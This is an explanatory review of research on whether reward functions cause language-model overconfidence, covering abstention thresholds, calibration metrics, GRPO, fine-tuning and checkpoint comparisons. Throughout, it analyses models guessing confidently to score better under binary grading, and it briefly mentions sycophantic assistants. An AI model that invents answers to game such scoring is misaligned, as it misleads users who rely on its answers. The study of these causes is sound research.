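# Changing reward functions as a causal test of where overconfidence in language models comes from

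## What is overconfidence in a language model, and when does a reward favour guessing?

A large language model is a program that writes text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and then picking one. The model is overconfident when it answers a question, or puts a probability on its answer, as if the answer were more likely to be correct than it is. For example, in May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, their first author, and told it to reply with a date only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). The model could have said "I don't know", but in three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three dates were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

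One explanation for overconfidence, the incentive explanation, is that training and testing reward guessing. Researchers have tested it by changing the reward and checking whether overconfidence changes too. They have rewarded models for declining to answer, scored the probabilities that models state, and changed the marking rules of tests. The results need careful interpretation because "overconfidence" covers several behaviours, and a reward may affect one but not another.

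### Three behaviours with one name

The birthday case is a failure to abstain, meaning to decline to answer. Measuring this kind of failure only requires counting declined questions and wrong answers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined 2.6% of the questions and got 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% and got 20.8% wrong. Their accuracies were close, but o4-mini, which guessed far more often, scored higher, with 20.6% of the questions correct against 16.0%.

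In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) measure this behaviour with a "hallucination rate". This is the share of the questions a model fails to get right that it answers wrongly instead of abstaining. Calculated from the SimpleQA numbers, the rate is about 97% for o4-mini and 25% for GPT-5-mini. Their firm, Artificial Analysis, still publishes the rate, using a version of its test that it revised in October 2026 to remove questions that had become too easy.

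Stated confidence is separate from the decision to answer. A model that writes "I am 90% sure" is overconfident if fewer than 90% of such answers are right. But a model can state its confidence accurately and still answer questions it gets wrong. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that answers every question wrongly and attaches 0% confidence to each answer. Its stated confidence is perfectly accurate, but all its answers are false, which is a problem if the user ignores the numbers.

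Another measure of confidence is token probability, the probability the model assigns to the text of its answer, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens. It is convenient because it doesn't require asking the model for its confidence. But it measures how likely the model is to produce that text, which, as Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, is not the probability that the answer is correct. For instance, if a true answer has two common spellings, its probability is split between them.

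Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that these signals are "not interchangeable", and the birthday case supports their warning. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts, which suggests that no single date had a token probability near 1. If so, the model was overconfident in giving an answer at all, but its output distribution was spread out, much as it should be for a fact it had not learned.

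### Calibration, and two ways of measuring it

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on five questions and gets three right, then states 60% confidence on five others and gets two right. Its accuracy is 60% in the first group and 40% in the second, below its stated confidence in both.

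Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the shortfall. To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. The gaps here are 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and each bin holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.25. Lower is better. ECE ignores the direction of the gap, so an underconfident model can have the same ECE as an overconfident one. The value also depends on where the researcher sets the bin boundaries.

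AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, five correct and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. If the correct answer has 90% confidence and the wrong one 60% in 9 pairs, the two tie in 12, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 4, the AUROC is (9 + 12/2)/25 = 0.60.

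Now keep the ten answers as they are and change only the confidence that the model states:

| Confidence on the first five / last five | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 90% / 60% | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 60% / 40% | 0 | 0.60 |
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0.50 |

In the bottom row, the model gives its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. This brings ECE to zero, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, but the confidence no longer distinguishes one answer from another. Moving from the top row to the middle one also corrects ECE, without changing how the answers rank by confidence. A fall in ECE is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones.

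Real models can score very differently on the two measures. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and rewarded it only for correctness. It reached 63.0% accuracy. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same scores it would get by writing "100%" after every answer. The token probabilities of the same answers had a similar ECE, 0.36, but an AUROC of 0.72, so they held some information about which answers were wrong that the stated confidence lacked. The researchers suggest the token probabilities were so high because the model usually settles on an answer in its written reasoning, which leaves little uncertainty when it writes the answer line.

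### How training makes some outputs likelier

Modern language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) stresses that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false. The resulting model is called a base model, and all later training is called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses. Preference training uses judgments of which response is better, either by fitting a reward model to those judgments and training the language model against it, or by training the language model on the judgments directly, as in DPO. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a checker scores each answer, usually with a binary reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong or the model abstains.

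Some developers release a copy of the model after each training stage, so outsiders can look for the stage at which a behaviour first appears. For example, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) used the SFT, preference-trained and final versions of four open models.

Pretraining and SFT train the model to reproduce text it is given. Reinforcement learning instead samples the model's own responses, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. It maximises expected reward, so, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes it, the model learns to produce outputs that score well on average.

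GRPO, a widely used algorithm of this kind, samples a group of responses to one question. It computes a weight for each response by subtracting the group's average reward from that response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. Suppose a group of eight contains two correct answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know". Under a binary reward, the average is 0.25. Each correct answer gets a weight of about +1.7, while the abstention and each wrong answer get about −0.6, so training discourages the abstention exactly as much as each wrong answer.

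If none of the eight had been correct, every reward would equal the average, every weight would be zero, and the step would not make abstention more or less likely. Training therefore directly discourages "I don't know" only on questions that the model sometimes gets right, perhaps by luck, although a habit of answering learned on those questions may well carry over to ones it never gets right.

### The answer threshold

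Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points (the error penalty). A model whose answer has probability *p* of being correct can expect

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)(-\lambda) = p - \lambda(1-p)$$

points from giving it. Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero. Rearranging *p* − λ + λ*p* > 0 gives

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

The right-hand side is the answer threshold. With no penalty it is 0, with a penalty of 1 it is 0.5, and with a penalty of 3 it is 0.75. The expected score for answering works out as follows:

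| Probability of being correct | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| 0.6 | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.6 |

The λ = 0 column is the binary reward, which never favours abstention because even a poor guess might be right, while "I don't know" always scores zero. OpenAI's example is a birthday guessed at random, which has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Binary scoring still favours that guess, but by the formula, any penalty above 1/364 of a point for a wrong answer would make abstaining the better choice.

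The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best way for a pattern-recognition system to reject an input instead of classifying it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with a version that assigns one penalty to errors and another to rejections. The system should reject an input whenever the expected penalty for classifying it exceeds the penalty for rejecting it. If the penalty is 1 for an error and *c* for a rejection, the system should reject when the probability of error, 1 − *p*, is greater than *c*. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) states that a threshold of *t* is Chow's rule with a rejection penalty of 1 − *t*.

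Experimenters write the same rule in different ways. Some pay *t* points for abstaining and nothing for an error, which gives the same threshold as a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*). (The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues lists the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2. The formula gives 3, and so does their later version.) Others use a ternary reward, with separate values for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer. Only the spacing of the values matters, and the threshold is

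$$\frac{\text{abstention} - \text{wrong}}{\text{correct} - \text{wrong}}.$$

*Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026) describes the "net score" that Anthropic used in a 2026 evaluation, which gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for an incorrect one and 0 for abstaining. This score therefore favours guessing whenever the guess has a better than even chance of being correct. On a true-or-false question, abstaining is never the better choice, because the likelier option always has a probability of at least one half. Abstaining could score better there only if the penalty for an incorrect answer exceeded 1.

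The analysis so far uses the actual probability of being correct, but a model has only an estimate of it. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026), which applies Chow's rule to systems that query medical databases, notes that the rule is optimal only when the probabilities are accurate. If λ = 3 and a model that is right 60% of the time on some class of questions bases its decisions on an estimate of 90%, it will answer when abstaining would be better and lose an average of 0.6 points per question.

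A wrong answer that should have been an abstention can have two causes. The model may overestimate its chance of being right, or its estimate may be fine and the reward may have set the threshold for answering at zero. Kalai and colleagues accept that no answer counts as overconfident when the instructions say errors carry no penalty and ask for a best guess. But people asking about birthdays seldom state a penalty, and a model trained at λ = 0 may keep answering as though the penalty were still zero.

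### What a binary reward does not pay for

The threshold argument is about whether to answer. It does not carry over unchanged to the other two behaviours.

A binary reward favours inflated token probabilities, at least in the limit of perfect optimisation. Suppose three candidate answers have chances of 50%, 30% and 20% of being correct. A model that produces each answer in proportion to its chance earns 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38 on average, while a model that always produces the first earns 0.5. Maximising expected reward therefore means putting all the probability on the first answer, even though it is right only half the time.

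A reward for correctness alone does not depend on the confidence a model states. If a model gives the same answer twice, once with "95% sure" and once with "40% sure", both responses earn 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) says this reward provides "no incentive for calibrated confidence", and Fan and colleagues add that nothing in the objective pushes down confidence in wrong answers. Nothing in it rewards higher confidence either. In the HotpotQA experiment described above, the correctness-only model was not asked for a confidence number during training. Damani and colleagues prompted it for one afterwards, so the reward had never scored the high confidence it reported.

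A binary reward encourages overconfident guessing because it treats an abstention as badly as an error. Its only direct effect on a model's stated confidence is to leave an inflated figure uncorrected. The inflation itself must come from an earlier stage of training or be a side effect of learning something else. An experiment that rewards "I don't know" therefore reverses an existing incentive. Scoring stated confidence with a rule under which honest probabilities score highest adds a new incentive, which could reduce overconfidence even if no reward had caused it.

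## What might cause overconfidence, and what does each explanation predict?

Experiments that change the reward are hard to interpret without knowing what each rival explanation of overconfidence predicts. The six main proposed causes are the grading of answers, the preferences of human raters, imitation of people who have knowledge the model lacks, the model's inability to tell which questions it can answer correctly, the training algorithm, and the chat format.

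### Errors from pretraining, guessing from grading

Kalai and colleagues make the fullest case for the incentive explanation. They start with pretraining, which involves no reward for guessing, and show that a base model will produce false statements even if every statement in its training text is true.

To do so, they compare writing with a simpler task, judging whether a given text is valid. Take all the plausible texts of some kind and divide them into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. Half the texts in the judging task come from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can do this task. It labels a text valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Then

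$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{judging}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is false, and err<sub>judging</sub> is the share of texts it misjudges. δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability of the texts above the cut-off under the model and their total probability under the training distribution.

The proof treats the two kinds of misjudgment separately. If the model labels a false text valid, it gives that text a probability above 1/|*E*|, so it will sometimes write it. The same text makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the judging task, hence the factor of 2. If the model labels a valid text false, it gives that text too little probability. But a calibrated model puts as much total probability below the cut-off as the training distribution does. The valid texts below the cut-off have a combined probability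 of at most |*V*|/|*E*|, so the rest goes to errors.

For example, suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text, and the model never abstains and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. That probability, 1/365, is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model labels every date false. It is wrong only about the true date, but that date makes up half the judging task, so its error rate on that task is 1/2. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7%, when the model generates a date. Its actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

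Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts are like this using a method due to Alan Turing. The share of a sample made up of items seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. A base model's hallucination rate should therefore be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should hallucinate on at least roughly 20% of birthday facts. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

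The 20% figure is the limit for very large amounts of data. The full bound subtracts (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples, and some smaller terms. For a calibrated model, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with 100 million. The bound assumes that the facts are random and unrelated, so no pattern helps the model infer them. It still holds if the training text contains plenty of "I don't know".

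Such a base model spreads its probability over the possible dates, as it should, so its token probabilities are not overconfident. It errs because it has to produce one date. Kalai and colleagues argue in their preprint that errors are inevitable only for base models. Later training could shift the probability to "I don't know", though the model would then no longer match the distribution of its training text.

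They argue that later training fails to do this because of how models are graded. Binary grading never favours abstention, so a model that guesses when unsure outscores an otherwise identical one that says it is unsure. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine used binary grading and gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms, so a benchmark can shape a model even if it is never used as a training reward.

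The explanation is hard to test in full because nobody can rerun years of developers' choices under different leaderboards. Kalai and colleagues did find, however, that four leading models abstained more when the question stated a higher penalty. *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* (MIT EECS, 2026) gives a narrower version of the explanation, in which reinforcement learning rewards a lucky guess as much as a carefully reasoned answer. An experimenter can change that reward and retrain the model.

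### Raters who cannot check

Preference training could reward confidence itself, which a binary reward does not. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, raised this possibility in a 2023 talk. According to the news site The Decoder, he said that training on human feedback relies on human approval, or "what's convincing, what sounds right". Raters often lack the information to verify a statement.

Suppose raters compare a confident wrong answer with a response that admits uncertainty. Raters who can check the facts pick the uncertain response, and the rest pick the wrong answer because it sounds better informed. If raters can check only 30% of the time, the wrong answer wins 70% of the comparisons. A reward model fitted to those judgments will score confident wording higher, and the language model will learn to produce it.

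*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) gives some indirect support to the idea that human raters reward confidence. Its review of the causes of hallucination cites work showing that raters prefer responses that agree with them and that five deployed assistants were systematically sycophantic. This shows that raters reward qualities other than accuracy, but not that confidence is one of them.

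Overconfidence could come from raters' preference for assertive wording or from the incentive to guess under binary grading. Both explanations involve the reward, but they predict different results when a developer replaces human raters with an automatic answer checker that gives a binary reward. Under the first, the pressure towards confident wording should disappear, while under the second, the model should keep guessing.

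### Imitating answers the model does not know

SFT has no separate reward for being right, and the people who wrote the example responses may know things that the model does not. Gao (2021) argues in *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated* that a model trained to imitate people who confidently state facts it doesn't know will guess such facts, then continue as confidently as if it had known them. Conversely, a model that knows more than its demonstrators will ask for information it does not need, so imitation should also produce underconfidence in some areas.

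Schulman's talk applied this argument to ChatGPT. Suppose the fine-tuning data include a question about the genre of *Star Wars*, with science fiction as the answer. The model learned that fact in pretraining, so the example trains it to give answers it already has. But if the data also include a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, and the model has never encountered *Solo*, it learns to answer even when it lacks the information. The people writing the examples cannot easily prevent this because they do not know which facts the model has learned. Schulman expected the problem to be worse when a small model trains on the output of a larger one.

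Schulman's remedy was to fine-tune the model on examples of expressing uncertainty and then use reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so. Goldberg (2023), in an essay expanding on the talk, suggested a ternary reward that is very high for a correct answer, medium-low for abstaining and strongly negative for a wrong answer. With values of 1, 0.2 and −1, for instance, answering would have a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being correct was above 0.6.

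Goldberg expected reinforcement learning to discourage invented answers in the long run because most of them would score badly. This only works if a wrong answer scores worse than an abstention. Under a binary reward the two score the same, so a habit of answering that began in SFT could survive reinforcement learning. The imitation and incentive explanations are compatible here because imitation explains why the habit starts and the incentive explains why it persists.

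In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in a controlled experiment. They asked the base model PaLM 2-S each factual question 170 times, with different example questions in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equally large sets of facts that differed in their share of unknown ones.

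The copies learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm because the copies had learned few of them. After 50 passes, the copies had learned all the unknown facts and made more mistakes on other questions. In a copy trained only on unknown facts, accuracy on the facts the base model had known best fell from 95.6% at the early stop to 55.8% after 50 passes. The damage also extended to types of question that were not in the fine-tuning data, which Gekhman and colleagues took as a sign that the model was learning to give ungrounded answers.

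Forgetting could also explain that result. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) tested the two explanations by teaching a model the countries of invented places. Some had city-like names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the harm came from practice at answering without knowledge, both sets should have done about the same damage. With a million invented places, accuracy on real places the model had known fell by 39 percentage points after training on the city-like names, but by no more than 4 after training on the identifiers. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with the stored facts they resemble.

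This is good evidence about forgetting, but it doesn't address most of Schulman's argument. Kaplan and colleagues counted only errors on questions that the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning. Schulman was worried about whether a model would invent an answer or abstain when it had never known the answer. Work by Kang and colleagues (2024) is more relevant to this. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises that work as showing that fine-tuned models respond to unknown questions with the kind of response that was paired with unknown examples in the fine-tuning data.

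In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach and removed unknown facts from the fine-tuning data. They split the responses into single claims, tested whether the base model, Qwen3-4B, could reliably recall each one, and rewrote the responses without those it could not. After training on the original responses, the model refused 4 of 500 requests for a biography, and Wikipedia supported 36.0% of the claims in the biographies it wrote. After training on the rewritten responses, it refused 252 requests, and Wikipedia supported 56.2% of the claims in the rest. The number of supported claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561.

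The rewriting procedure could also turn a response into a refusal if too little of it survived, so some of the change may come from imitating refusals. But Becker and colleagues report that they also reproduced the effect by varying only the share of known claims in the data. I give that comparison more weight than the main results.

### Whether a model can tell what it knows

A model might answer wrongly because nothing inside it distinguishes the facts it knows from those it doesn't. Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, said in a talk that pretrained models "can't tell fact from fiction". If that is literally true, no reward can make a model abstain on the right questions.

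Changing the reward could reduce a model's wrong answers even if the model cannot recognise its errors. Suppose a model is right on 40% of questions and has no idea which ones. It does best by answering every question when the error penalty is below 2/3 of a point and abstaining on all of them when the penalty is higher. A rise in accuracy on the questions the model still answers is therefore better evidence that it can recognise its errors than a fall in wrong answers.

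Gekhman and colleagues' experiment provides such a test. They took a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers for those facts with "I don't know". The resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. The model trained on the original answers answered every question and got 43.0% right. If the abstentions had been random, accuracy on the remaining questions would have stayed near 43%, so the abstaining model was using some information about its chances of being right. That information may have been crude, such as which kinds of question tend to be hard. It was certainly imperfect, because the share of all questions answered correctly fell from 43% to about 36%.

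The claim that models cannot evaluate their own answers at all is thus hard to defend, and Müller and colleagues also cite evidence that larger models can do so reasonably well. A partial inability is much more plausible, and it would limit how far any reward could reduce overconfidence without also reducing the number of correct answers.

### The algorithm and the chat format

A reward that favours abstention can still fail to teach a model to abstain. For instance, when all the responses in a GRPO group are wrong, they get the same score, so an error penalty has no effect. Goldberg pointed out the general problem that reinforcement learning can't reinforce "I don't know" if the model never says it.

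GRPO can also cancel the effect of changing the penalty for wrong answers. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, dividing by the standard deviation produces the same weights whether a wrong answer loses 1 point or 9. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that also contain a correct answer. Gao identified another possible distortion in the many algorithms that penalise a model for moving away from its starting point. That penalty applies to corrections to the model's calibration as much as to any other change, so overconfidence learned by imitation could survive under a reward that discourages it.

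The chat-format explanation applies mainly to stated confidence. A chat model receives a conversation as a series of marked turns, with its own answers in the assistant's turns. If training has taught it to treat text in those turns as reliable, it may state high confidence in an answer because of where the answer appears. Schulman's talk described a related behaviour, in which a model continues an earlier mistake because it is completing a pattern, but that can happen in any text. To isolate the effect of the chat format, an experimenter would have to move the same answer into the user's turn and see whether the stated confidence falls.

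### What each explanation predicts

The table takes each explanation as if it were the only cause.

| Explanation | Reward changes, all else fixed | Reward fixed, another factor changes | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Guessing falls as errors cost more than abstention, and rises again under a binary reward | Guessing persists | Makes errors, but with calibrated token probabilities |
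| Preference rewards | Confident wording fades once it stops earning reward | Confident wording persists if the raters' preferences stay the same | No added taste for confident wording |
| Imitation | New training may overwrite the habit, but the habit predates the reward | Invented answers fall when the SFT data match what the model knows | Has not yet learned to answer every question |
| Inability | Abstention may rise, but accuracy on answered questions does not | Improves only if the model gains better information about its own knowledge | Cannot separate its right answers from its wrong ones |
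| Training algorithm | Little change, or change in the wrong direction | Overconfidence changes with the algorithm | Unaffected |
| Chat format | Stated confidence may fall, but still depends on whose turn holds the answer | Stated confidence falls when the answer moves to the user's turn | Little or no effect of turns |

Rewarding abstention should reduce wrong answers whether overconfidence comes from incentives, imitation or inability, so a drop in wrong answers doesn't show which one is the cause. If the cause is incentives, guessing when unsure no longer earns more reward than abstaining. If it is imitation, reinforcement learning replaces a habit the model learned in supervised fine-tuning. If it is inability, meaning the model doesn't know when it is wrong, the model can still give fewer wrong answers by abstaining on every question.

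Comparing a base model with the finished model has a similar weakness. If the base model is better calibrated, that rules out only inability and leaves five other explanations. Researchers can narrow these down by checking calibration after each training stage, provided that each stage changes only one thing.

The result is also ambiguous if abstention does not increase after the reward changes. The model may be unable to tell when to abstain, the algorithm's updates may not have reflected the new reward, or SFT may have left the model with no abstentions to reinforce.

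Keeping the reward fixed and changing only the SFT data, the algorithm or the position of the answer separates the explanations better, because each change tests one explanation at a time. The incentive explanation also makes the distinctive prediction that a model that already abstains appropriately will start guessing if it is trained with a binary reward.

All six explanations could be partly true of the same model. Pretraining could leave it with gaps in its knowledge, SFT could teach it to answer anyway, raters could favour answers without hedges, and a binary reward could reinforce guessing. The causes could also depend on one another. An error penalty might not reduce overconfidence in a model that never abstains, yet work well after a little fine-tuning on "I don't know" answers. The size of the reward's effect would then depend on earlier training, so no fixed share of overconfidence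 could be attributed to incentives.

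## At which stage of training does overconfidence appear?

If overconfidence comes from rewards, it should grow once training starts to use them. Researchers can check this by comparing checkpoints, the copies of a model that some developers release after each stage. Most of these comparisons measure confidence by token probability, because a base model assigns a probability to every answer even though it has not been trained to state its confidence.

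### Near-certain errors before and after post-training

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five base models and their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. The models' developers had trained the instruction-tuned versions further to follow instructions and hold conversations. The researchers measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's tokens, so that long answers would not score lower merely for being long. They counted the wrong answers that scored 95% or more.

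| Model | Wrong answers at 95%+, base | Wrong answers at 95%+, tuned | Share of 95%+ answers that are wrong, base | Share of 95%+ answers that are wrong, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

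Wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence became 10 to 35 times as common after tuning. That ratio exaggerates the loss of calibration, because the tuned models also gave many more correct answers at that confidence level. The last two columns, calculated from the same counts, account for this. A calibrated model should be wrong on no more than 5% of such answers. All five base models stayed within that limit, while the tuned models' error rates were two to five times the limit.

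The tuned models were also 8 to 11 percentage points less accurate in these results, which would raise ECE even if their confidence had not changed. But the paper's breakdown by dataset, which covers the same questions, shows accuracy rising after tuning, from 28.5% to 38.2% for Mistral-7B on one of the two datasets. These results cannot both describe the same experiment. Near-certain errors increase at least tenfold in both sets of figures, so that finding is more reliable than any conclusion about accuracy.

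To see which stage was responsible, Huang and colleagues turned to Tülu 3, an open series of checkpoints built on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Checkpoint | Wrong at 95%+ (share of all questions) | Correct at 95%+ (share of all questions) | Share of 95%+ answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.28% | 6.49% | 4.1% |
| After SFT | 1.16% | 13.25% | 8.0% |
| After DPO | 2.79% | 21.29% | 11.6% |
| After RLVR | 3.83% | 24.62% | 13.5% |

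SFT quadrupled the near-certain errors before training had used any preferences or rewards. This is hard to reconcile with the view that overconfidence comes only from rewards. It fits the imitation explanation better, although if the example responses came from another chat model, SFT could also have passed on overconfidence that rewards had produced in that model. The later stages still account for about three quarters of the total increase. RLVR, which uses a binary reward, added 1.04 percentage points, slightly more than SFT did.

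Answers in the Tülu 3 series averaged about three tokens at every stage, so their length can't explain the trend. Length does confound a second series, Zephyr, in which near-certain errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT and then rose to 655 after DPO. The SFT checkpoint answered in full sentences, whose ordinary connecting words lower the average probability. Huang and colleagues point out that the model's uncertainty about its first token fell throughout. But the first token of a full sentence is often just an opening word, so the Zephyr results provide little evidence about SFT either way.

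### How much comes from the chat format?

To find out how much the chat template (the fixed text that marks each turn) mattered, Huang and colleagues also gave three tuned models plain question-and-answer prompts and counted near-certain errors again. (These counts match the paper's breakdown by dataset, so they differ from those in the first table.)

| Model | Base | Tuned, chat template | Tuned, plain prompt | Share of the increase that disappears |
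|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 49% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 85% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 66% |

Without the template, the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many near-certain errors as the base models. Huang and colleagues conclude that the changed weights account for most of the overconfidence, but their counts support this only for Mistral-7B, and only narrowly. In the other two models, removing the template eliminated most of the increase.

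The test also changed more than the template. According to the prompts in the paper's appendix, the chat version included an instruction to reply with only a name, and the plain version did not. The base models' prompts included two worked examples, while the plain prompts for the tuned models had none. Some of the drop could therefore come from longer or differently worded answers.

A multiple-choice test avoids this problem because every answer is a single letter. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six base models with their tuned versions on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. The average ECE of the token probabilities was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the tuned models without the template and 0.22 with it, so the template caused only about a sixth of the increase. Accuracy rose in all six pairs, which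 shows that calibration can worsen without a loss of accuracy. *DiCal* (2026) also describes Llama-3.1-8B as well calibrated on MMLU before post-training and overconfident afterwards.

Stated confidence, by contrast, is already poorly calibrated in base models. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a percentage, the base models had an average ECE of 0.39, compared with 0.61 for the tuned models in chat format. The model that Damani and colleagues started from was also badly overconfident in its stated confidence. Post-training therefore can't be the origin of the error, though it evidently makes it worse.

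Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested the chat-format explanation by showing tuned models a question with an answer already filled in, in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and asking how likely the answer was to be correct. The models were more confident in the same answer when it was in the assistant's turn. If they had simply been flattering the user, they would have been more confident in the user's answer. The average difference was 18 percentage points when the models gave a percentage and 27 when they chose a phrase between "very low" and "very high". For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the differences were 11 and 22 points.

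Presenting the answer as the user's therefore reduced overconfidence without any retraining. For the percentages, ECE fell by 0.18 on average, ranging from 0.02 in the larger Llama model to 0.35 in the larger Qwen model. Part of the improvement was easy to get because the models rated all four options for each question, three of which were wrong, so almost any general drop in confidence would have improved their calibration. The wording also changed slightly, from "your answer" to "the answer". But the difference persisted on open-ended questions, which had no listed options.

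This experiment didn't change any reward, so a reward-based explanation of stated confidence must also account for the effect of format. Rewards could still matter, since a model may have learned during post-training to treat text in the assistant's turn as reliable, perhaps because training rewarded responses that stayed consistent with their earlier claims.

### One starting model, several kinds of training

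Developers' checkpoints differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of each training method. Two studies applied several methods to one model, using the same problems. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B with SFT, GRPO and DPO on 35,000 examples. For multiple-choice tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label. For open-ended tasks, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "yes".

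| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT made overconfidence worse in Tülu 3 but nearly eliminated miscalibration in Xie and colleagues' experiments. Much of the difference comes from the training data. Xie and colleagues included the model's own answers, labelled as right or wrong, so SFT directly taught the model how often such answers were correct. The SFT loss is lowest when the probability the model assigns to "yes", meaning that an answer is right, equals the share of those answers that are correct.

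GRPO used the same labels but gave a binary reward for a correct "yes" or "no". If an answer has a 44% chance of being correct, the model earns the most reward by saying "no" every time. After GRPO, the model came close to doing this. Xie and colleagues sorted the answers to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, into ten groups by confidence. After GRPO, one group was 44% correct and had an average confidence of 1%, while the next was 67% correct and had an average confidence of 96%. After SFT, the corresponding groups were 44% and 64% correct, with average confidences of 46% and 64%.

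This is good evidence that a binary reward pushes token probabilities to extremes, as the argument about expected reward predicts. The extremes can be too low as well as too high. The experiment gives weaker support to the paper's broader claim that reinforcement learning and DPO induce overconfidence, because ECE fell under both. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the results mainly show that further reinforcement learning did not remove the miscalibration it started with.

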